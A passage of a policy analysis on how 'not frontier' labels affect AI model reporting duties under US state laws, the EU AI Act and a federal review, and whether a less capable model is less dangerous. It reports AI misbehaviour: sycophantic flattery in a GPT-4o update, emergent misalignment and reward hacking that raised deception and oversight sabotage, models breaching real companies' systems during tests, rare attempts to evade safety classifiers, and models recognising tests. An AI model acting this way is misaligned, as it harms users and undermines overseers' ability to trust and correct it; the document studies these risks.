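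The law defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified". Each large frontier developer must instead explain, in a safety framework it publishes, how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. A developer could choose a numerical test, such as the fourfold increase in effective compute that Anthropic used in 2025. It could also write that its safety team will decide case by case, which the text doesn't clearly forbid.

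A developer must follow the rule it publishes. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. A precise rule is therefore riskier for the developer than a vague one, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a numerical limit than that it misjudged what was "substantial".

Even when SB 53 requires a report, it does not prescribe particular tests. The developer summarises the assessments it made under its own framework. If that framework allows a light review for a release that does not advance the frontier, the report can be thin too. If SB 53 had applied to GPT-4.1 in 2025 and the model had met the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to publish a report, though not necessarily one with new tests on weapons or cyberattacks.

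#### False claims and outside checks

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

A claim that a model "is not frontier" may, on its own, be too general to count as a statement about catastrophic risk. The prohibition would more plausibly cover a claim that a model needs no weapons testing because it is weaker than an earlier one, if the developer had test results showing otherwise. But this part of the law covers only frontier models, so it would not apply to the same claim about a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

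Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a release is above the threshold, because transparency reports don't have to include training compute. For example, OpenAI did not disclose how it trained GPT-4.1, so readers can't tell whether the same model would count as frontier if it were released today.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. An employee in that role who knew that the company had miscounted its training compute could therefore report it with legal protection.

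Whether a model legally counts as a frontier model also affects incident reporting after release. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models within 15 days, but only encourages them to report incidents involving other foundation models.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's 10^26 threshold, its method of counting later training and its rule about new or substantially modified models. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they decide that a modification is substantial, while California's text does not include the words "in detail".

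The original act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was broader in one respect. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered not only models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, but also smaller models distilled from them. Cooley reports that the amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause.

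The removal matters for small models. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a small one from scratch with 2 × 10^25. New York's original definition would have covered the small model if the large one cost enough. The amended definition covers the small model only if its own training reaches 10^26 operations. That training probably falls short, although the wording leaves some room to argue that it includes generating the large model's answers.

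Distillation differs from fine-tuning in this respect. If the company had made the small model by modifying the large one, for example by removing parts and training the rest further, the large model's original training would count. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore have different legal status because the company made them differently.

The act mostly does not cover companies that build on other firms' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on another developer's model is not a frontier developer. It is less clear whether the act covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning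 does not make a company a frontier developer. Still, Cooley advises companies that retrain frontier models to check whether the act covers them.

Unlike California, New York has a new office that can write rules to implement its act. The office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also consider additional reporting requirements, and could presumably define when a modification is substantial. New York's penalties for repeat violations are also higher, at up to $3 million compared with California's $1 million.

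Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act adopts the same compute threshold and wording on updates, and its definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the act leaves "substantial" modification undefined.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within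 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor could therefore check whether a company followed its own rule when it decided that an update needed no report, which a reader of a system card cannot do. But the auditor assesses compliance with the act, and a company may comply by following a rule that is too lenient. The act does not clearly authorize the auditor to replace that rule with a better one.

Lawyers also disagree about when Illinois will start requiring transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists them among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028. The act sets that date for the framework and the audit, but its subsection on the reports has no date. Latham & Watkins gives 1 January 2027 as the act's general effective date, so the basic report may be due a year before the framework. Most affected developers will already have to publish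 nearly the same report under California law.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

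The compute figure stands in for a relative test. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a release can qualify by matching the best existing model without advancing the frontier. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models in 2025, when several companies had models near the frontier.

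#### "Similarly safe or safer"

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary guidance on how to comply with the EU AI Act. A developer that does not sign it must still meet its legal duties another way.

Signatories can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. An article on Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describe at least three conditions:

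- There must be an earlier model that the developer has already shown to comply with the Code. A strong model that nobody has assessed cannot serve as the comparison.
- The new model must perform comparably to that model on benchmarks.
- The developer must apply similar safeguards to the new model. In the talk's example, a developer trains Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku tiers together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and then applies similar protections to the two smaller models.

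The developer has to demonstrate the similarity, so a sentence in a launch announcement would not be enough. If it succeeds, it avoids considerable work. According to the wiki article, the Code otherwise requires independent outside evaluators, unless the developer cannot find a qualified one. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. The speaker in the talk calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives an example in which most of the work goes into Opus, with little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

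This is the closest legal counterpart to a statement such as "does not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview", since both use evidence about one model to justify doing less work on another. The Code, however, requires the earlier model to have been through the process, and its comparison covers safeguards as well as benchmark scores.

The order of release also affects how much work a developer has to do. A company that assesses Opus first can use it as the reference for Sonnet and Haiku. If it releases Haiku first, then Sonnet, then Opus, each may be clearly stronger than the last and could need its own full assessment.

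Benchmark results will not always be clear. Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos Preview on most life-science tests but scored higher on the DNA-screening test, a result Anthropic attributed to faulty grading. Under the Code, a company in that position would use its own explanation to justify leaving out the independent evaluators who could check that explanation.

If the new model is weaker on every relevant test and has the same safeguards, a second outside evaluation would probably reveal little. The exemption is much harder to justify when the developer has to explain away one of the results.

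### The federal review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026), the order asks companies to voluntarily submit frontier models to the government 30 days before a full public release.

In this review, the government decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by assessing its "advanced cyber capabilities", not its training compute. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, administers the benchmarks, which are classified. The threshold had not yet been set when the order appeared, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

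A cyber capability test can cover an efficient small model that a compute threshold would miss. But if the benchmarks stay secret, customers and journalists cannot check whether a company correctly treated its release as outside the category.

### One release under each regime

In this hypothetical example, a large developer gives a year-old base model more reinforcement learning, sells the result as a better coding model and announces that the release is "not a frontier model". The table shows how the laws would apply at three levels of total training compute, assuming that the company sells the model in all these places and has signed the EU Code.

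| Regime | Total of 4 × 10^25 | Rises from 9 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26 | Rises from 2 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No transparency report | Report due | Report due if the release is "new" or "substantially modified" |
| New York, from 2027 | No transparency report | Report due | As in California, unless regulators write a clearer rule |
| Illinois | No transparency report | Report due, from 2027 or 2028 | As in California; annual audits from 2028 |
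| EU | Presumed to have systemic risk; less work if "similarly safe or safer" | Same | Same |
| Federal order | Voluntary review, depending on cyber capability | Same | Same |

State law is clearest for the middle column. Because the previous version was not a frontier model, the update is a new frontier model rather than a modified version of an existing one. The company must therefore publish a report, however small the improvement.

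In the last column, the previous version was already a frontier model. The company's framework might count an update as substantial only if it increases dangerous capabilities. If the model writes better software but does no better on cybersecurity tests, the company could conclude that it does not have to file a report. But the company has also given the model a new name and sells it as a separate product, so "new frontier model" is a natural description. If that description is right, the size of the change is irrelevant. None of the three state laws includes a rule for choosing between these readings.

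A cautious company can avoid the question by publishing a system card for every named release, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The ambiguity matters more to a company that wants to publish nothing.

In Europe, the company would have to show that the new coding ability leaves the model similarly safe. It could reasonably argue this if the model had become better at designing web pages but no better at finding software vulnerabilities. The argument would be hard to defend if the model had also learned to write working attacks. The federal reviewers would be interested in the same distinction, but the company could decline to take part in their review.

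### Fixed thresholds and relative ones

A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply before training starts, and it does not depend on how a company describes its model. Its weakness is that developers find ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that first took 10^26 operations could be matched two years later with 2.5 × 10^25, and the state laws would not cover the newer model.

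The threshold can also become too broad. If the leading companies were training models with 10^28 operations, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have used one-fiftieth as much computation and might be well behind theirs, but California law would still count it as a frontier model.

California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that they wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which might require more legislation.

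By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Those considerations favour a definition based on training compute over one based on capability tests, because test results are available only after training and vary with the tester's methods. The department can only recommend a change, so the compute threshold will stay at 10^26 operations until the legislature amends it.

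A relative test keeps up with the technology better, but someone has to choose the earlier model and decide how large a difference matters. Under the state laws, the developer largely makes these decisions for updates. The laws also leave open whether a "substantially modified version" is judged against the last model on sale or the last one with a transparency report. If it is judged against the last model on sale, a series of small updates could add up to a large change without any of them needing a report.

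It is sensible to use a fixed threshold to decide which models the law covers and a relative test to decide which updates need a report, because developers then don't need a new report for every bug fix. But the relative test should compare each update with the last model that had a full report. New York's regulators may be able to require this by rule. In California, a developer can adopt it in its own framework, and would then be legally bound to follow it.

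## Whether a model that is no more capable is no more dangerous

When a developer announces that a new model is no more capable than an earlier one, the new model is often no more dangerous either, but this depends on more than capability. The full argument that it is no more dangerous has five premises.

| Premise | What it states | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The developer properly assessed the comparison model and accepted its risk | An assessment that others can read and that later events have not undermined |
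| Capability | The new model exceeds the comparison model in no ability that matters for harm | Results for each dangerous ability, with equal effort spent on both models |
| Propensity | The new model's tendencies are no worse | Tests of the new model's behaviour, and monitoring of its use |
| Safeguards | The new model's safeguards are as strong | Attempts to defeat them on the new model, set up as customers will get it |
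| Access | The new model reaches no more users and no more dangerous uses | A forecast of who will use it, for what and at what price |

If all five are true, the new model should be about as safe as the old one, and a developer that accepted the old risk can accept the new one.

The statement "does not advance the capability frontier" addresses only the premise about capability. It may not establish even that premise, because a model that is no more capable overall can still do better on some tests, as Opus 5 did.

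A release can fail one of these premises and still be safe. For example, a much weaker model with slightly looser safeguards may be less dangerous than the model before it. But a developer that relies on this trade-off has to explain why the lower capability outweighs the looser safeguards, which a capability ranking doesn't show.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model's propensities are what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Developers change them often. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. In April 2025 it issued one that it expected to be "fairly subtle" and withdrew it within days.

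According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores a model's answers in post-training with several reward signals, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

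Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checked the model for safety, had staff try it and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though most of their concern was about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

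OpenAI tested a model for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only if it was "potentially frontier". Those tests would probably not have caught this problem anyway. The update caused harm in ordinary conversations, while the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users.

The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

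OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch process, and listed as one of its lessons that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the user trial looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

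The case is good evidence that a model's propensities can get worse without any notable gain in capability. The update presumably did not advance the capability frontier, and knowing that would not have revealed the problem. But a single case cannot show how often small updates go wrong.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

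*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code did not.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions its authors had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

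Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After GPT-4o had learned to give wrong advice about cars, it suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for developers because subtle errors are harder to find in training data.

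Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the model became broadly misaligned. Rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes in real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

Training the insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely. A short round of extra training can therefore make a model behave much better or much worse.

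#### Later replications

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect, though not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o. They also compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models, running each comparison twice. Insecure code led to significantly more misalignment both times in only two models, once in three, and neither time in the other seven.

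Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. They therefore see emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. This is reassuring for developers who check a model's behaviour during training, but a developer who checks only its coding score would not know when to stop. The two consistently affected models were also among the largest, each with more than 200 billion parameters.

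Some later misalignment rates are higher than the original ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27% to 35% of the time.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested training data with no malicious content. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences, 4.5% did. They compare this with the 4.0% that another group found after training on deliberately misaligned code, and conclude that harmless changes in training data can also cause misaligned answers. Because harmless and harmful training gave similar scores, the test may be measuring something other than malice.

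#### Stable capability, different behaviour

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether behaviour can change while capability stays the same. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 new models. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside each dataset's subject. They measured capability separately, with tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

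They scored each change in behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

For example, if a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 44% afterwards, the change is 0.24 / 0.80, or 0.30. Zero means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves in every answer after training.

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original capability on average. Their average change in behaviour ranged from 0.001 to 0.306. The largest change was in Llama-3.3-70B, which lost only 1.7 points of capability, so the change would have been easy to miss from capability scores alone.

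There are some reasons for caution about the study's results. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset and used other language models to judge the answers. Their capability tests did not cover dangerous skills. Many models also became less coherent, and the researchers left incoherent answers out of the behaviour scores.

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, with scores of 0.079 and 0.001. Newer models may resist bad training better, but the researchers think the Qwen result could come from its unusual architecture, which limited how much of the model their method could change. Gemma-4-31B still became considerably more deceptive, changing by 0.425 on that behaviour alone.

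Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, since the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, too few to show an effect that becomes consistent only above 200 billion.

A single misalignment score can also hide important differences. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer claiming that a new model's propensities are no worse should therefore compare each propensity separately.

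Most of these researchers set out to make their models worse, whereas developers try to improve theirs, so the rates don't indicate how often a commercial update will be misaligned. They do show that a developer cannot substitute capability tests for tests of behaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest also checking a model's internal activity. They found a pattern inside GPT-4o, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. In some cases, the researchers could use the pattern to detect that a training procedure was going wrong before their behaviour tests showed it.

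### Opus 4.7 in real organisations' systems

Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial release, did not advance the company's capability frontier. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the model was one of three that had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected.

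In four runs, Opus 4.7 gained access to a real company's systems, where it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic described this as the only case in which a model continued after working out that it was probably in a real environment. In two of the runs, Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded that the testers had included the company on purpose.

Mythos 5 continued because it concluded, despite evidence to the contrary, that it was still in a simulation. Its actions affected 15 real systems. The internal research model stopped once it confirmed that its target was real. Anthropic said this pattern is "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but that it would need more tests to be confident (Quartz, 2026).

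If Anthropic is right about the pattern, the weaker model is the more dangerous one in this situation, so ranking models by capability can give the wrong order of danger. The evidence is thin, however, because there were only three incidents and the models faced different scenarios. Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic had compared with Opus 4.7, was not involved in any of them. It is also debatable which model behaved worst, since Mythos 5 affected more systems even though it misread the situation.

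The people who set up the tests share the responsibility, because a properly closed simulation would have prevented all three incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists similar incidents during tests at Google and Meta.

Anthropic wrote that the models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally adds before a general release. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the models' tendencies than about the products customers use.

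It is difficult to prove that a new model's propensities are no worse, because serious misbehaviour can be very rare. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found that fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. The rate for Mythos 5 was about the same.

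A developer who runs 1,000 tests for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no examples. A second model that does the same thing once in 100,000 runs will almost certainly show none. The developer would probably report identical results for the two models, even though the first shows the behaviour ten times as often. Monitoring after release can detect some of these differences because it covers far more runs, but by then the model is already in use.

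### Wider access and different safeguards

The premise that both models are equally accessible is false when a developer compares a general-access model with a restricted one. For example, Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos Preview, but any customer could use it.

A made-up example shows how much the number of users can matter. Suppose 100 approved users have access to a strong model, and ten million people have access to a weaker one. In both groups, one user in 10,000 tries to cause serious harm. Each of those attempts has a 20% chance of success with the strong model and a 10% chance with the weaker one. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.002 with the strong model and 100 with the weaker one.

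If safeguards on the weaker model stop 99% of the attempts, the expected number falls from 100 to 1, but if they stop only 98%, it falls to 2. A drop of one percentage point in the share of attempts stopped can therefore double the harm, even though the model is no more capable.

If even the strong model gives almost no help with a particular attack, wide access adds little risk. Anthropic made a similar argument about Mythos Preview when it judged that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even with general access.

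For the two risks that came with the general release of Opus 4.8 (undermining other AI developers and undermining major governments), Anthropic compared the model with Opus 4.7 instead of Mythos Preview.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 is sensible, because outsiders were already using Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.8 was more capable. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models can build software attacks, it scored 5.45 out of 16, compared with 3.66 for Opus 4.7 and 9.90 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the new model was "no more capable", and argued instead that the improvement over Opus 4.7 was too small to raise these two risks significantly. That may well be right, but it depends on a judgement about how much the model improved.

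Anthropic also acknowledged that it can monitor its model much less closely in other organisations than in its own offices. It relied more on the finding that Opus 4.8 was unlikely to have a propensity to undermine anyone.

#### The same safeguards on another model

The same safeguards may not protect a new model as well as they protected the previous one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less able than Opus 4.7 to resist prompt injection in several settings. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it will follow them. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap, but they had to stop more attacks that the model itself did not resist. A developer can find out whether safeguards still work well enough only by testing them on the new model.

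Developers sometimes change safeguards deliberately. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocked such searches in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need them.

Taken literally, the safeguards premise fails for Opus 5. Anthropic still had a reasonable case for the exception, because Opus 5 was far behind Mythos 5 at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, and people who maintain software need to find its flaws. A developer has to explain this sort of trade-off, because the overall capability ranking would have been the same with or without the exception.

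#### Cheaper models

A lower price can widen access without making anything new possible. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reports that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 matched Fable on most tasks at a 20% lower price.

A 20% discount lets fraudsters, as well as honest customers, buy 25% more work with the same budget. This should matter most for harms that depend on volume, such as personalised scams or fake online accounts. It should matter much less for a biological weapon, because using a model probably costs little compared with a laboratory and skilled staff.

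Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same safeguards as Fable for cybersecurity, biology and AI model design. These reduce the risk from cheaper access in those fields, but the lower price may still increase the total amount of other misuse.

### When the earlier assessment was incomplete

All these comparisons depend on the developer having properly assessed the earlier model. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 shows how an assessment can be inadequate without anyone noticing.

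In April 2026 Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as the baseline when it assessed Opus 4.7. It did not yet know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real organisation's systems during a test in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's July search missed the records of that test. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR.

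Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, so Anthropic now knows much more about its earlier models than it did in April.

The problem grows when developers compare models in a chain. Suppose a company fully assesses one model, then approves each of the next five because it seems no more dangerous than the one before. If each judgement has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a company that reuses the same tests will keep missing any problem those tests can't detect.

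#### Small steps

Even when every comparison is accurate, small increases can add up. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro later scored 161.3, a gain of 11.3 points. OpenAI's record-setting models between those two raised the score by 0.3 to 3.3 points at a time.

These models only illustrate the arithmetic, because OpenAI did not call them "not frontier". Under the formula behind the index, if GPT-5 scores 50% on a benchmark and scores rise with capability at a steepness of 0.1, the largest single step would raise the score to 58%, while all the steps together would raise it to 76%.

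Even if a developer could truthfully say with each release that risk had barely changed, it would be wrong to conclude that the last model was about as safe as the first.

#### Marginal and cumulative risk

Writers on AI policy disagree in a similar way about marginal risk, which is what a release adds to existing dangers, and cumulative risk, which is the total.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues helped to popularise the marginal approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that people assessing openly released models should ask how much risk those models add beyond that from closed models and existing technology, such as web search. This prevents critics from blaming a new model for dangers that would exist without it. If an equally capable model with the same safeguards is already available to everyone, withholding a second one will prevent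 little harm.

The marginal approach misses accumulated risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a society would accept a 1% annual chance of a certain kind of disaster, and ten releases each add 0.2 percentage points. Each addition looks small, but together they add 2 percentage points, twice the risk the society would accept.

Anthropic uses the cumulative approach in its Risk Reports and the marginal one in its system cards. In the Opus 4.8 card, the company said that alignment risk was unchanged from Mythos Preview and described it as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". A reader who saw only that Opus 4.8 added no significant risk would miss the earlier increase.

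A fixed capability threshold also guards against a gradual build-up of capability, because it does not move when a new model comes out. KTVU reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for regulators to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a rule, a developer that crossed a threshold could not justify the new model by pointing out that its previous one was almost as capable.

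The marginal approach is useful for deciding whether a particular release makes things worse, but deciding whether the resulting risk is acceptable requires an estimate of the total risk. The marginal approach also requires the right baseline. Most of the public had never been able to use Mythos Preview, so its existence did not mean they already had access to what Opus 4.8 could do.

### Replies in defence of the comparison

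Weapons experts have limited time, so it makes sense to save most of it for the models that improve most. That argument is strong for expensive tests of capability, but it does not justify skipping tests of propensity, many of which are automated and fairly cheap. OpenAI needed a sycophancy test, not a team of biologists, to find the problem with its GPT-4o update, and it needed to take its own testers' doubts more seriously.

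A newer model may also behave better than the one it replaces. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 in most of the company's alignment measures. It said the new model took fewer reckless or destructive actions and was less likely than any earlier model to hide flaws in code. A long delay in releasing Opus 4.8 would have kept customers on Opus 4.7.

Opus 5 continued the trend. Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit, and it cooperated with misuse less than any other model the company tested. But it invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

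These results may not fully carry over to real use, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found more signs of this in Opus 4.8 than in earlier models. When it adjusted the model's internal activity to make the tests seem more realistic, deception and cooperation with misuse rose modestly, but self-preservation and power-seeking did not. The Straits Times reports that Opus 5.5 achieved Anthropic's best alignment results yet but often suspected that it was being tested, which the company admitted makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

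Defenders can also point out that developers rarely rely on capability alone. After a long alignment assessment, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not significantly raise alignment risk, since it was less capable than Mythos Preview and better aligned than Opus 4.7. OpenAI now treats bad behaviour as a reason to block a model's launch, whether or not the model is at the frontier.

This is a fair defence of the companies that do such tests and publish the results, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the capability claim. OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in the month between releasing GPT-4.1 and publishing its first safety results for GPT-4.1.

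## What the label does to public debate about the pace of AI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI companies should slow down at "the frontier". A promise like that covers only the models a company counts as frontier. If the company says its next model does not advance the frontier, it can release the model on schedule without breaking the promise.

In 2023 Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Because the letter named GPT-4, readers could tell roughly which systems it covered, and the limit would have stayed the same as newer models appeared, unlike the limit in a promise about "the frontier".

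### The dispute over Claude 3

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, critics said the company had promised not to advance the capability frontier and had now advanced it.

Anthropic's written statements were narrower. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. This applied to publishing research, not to selling models. Anthropic also wrote that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022 and began to deploy Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. That account describes a past decision and includes no commitment about later models, though a reader could easily take it for a policy.

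Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until the company had strong enough safety measures, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Under that rule, Anthropic could release even the best model in the world if it had the protections required for that model's level.

People who described private conversations reported a stronger commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, said he had understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen then wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had gotten a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research, release only second-best ones, and wait for a rival to move first.

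Anthropic's actions at the time make these second-hand accounts more believable. TIME reports that Amodei decided in the summer of 2022 not to release the first Claude because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei said he suspected he had made the right choice, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Holding back the first Claude did not commit Anthropic to holding back later models.

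It is also debatable whether Claude 3 would have broken the promise Moskovitz described. TIME calls it "by some measures" the most capable public system at the time, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. But GPT-4 was already a year old, and Anthropic could have argued that a small lead over it was not a "meaningful" advance. Nobody could settle the question, because no published text stated the promise, which models to compare, or how large a gain would count.

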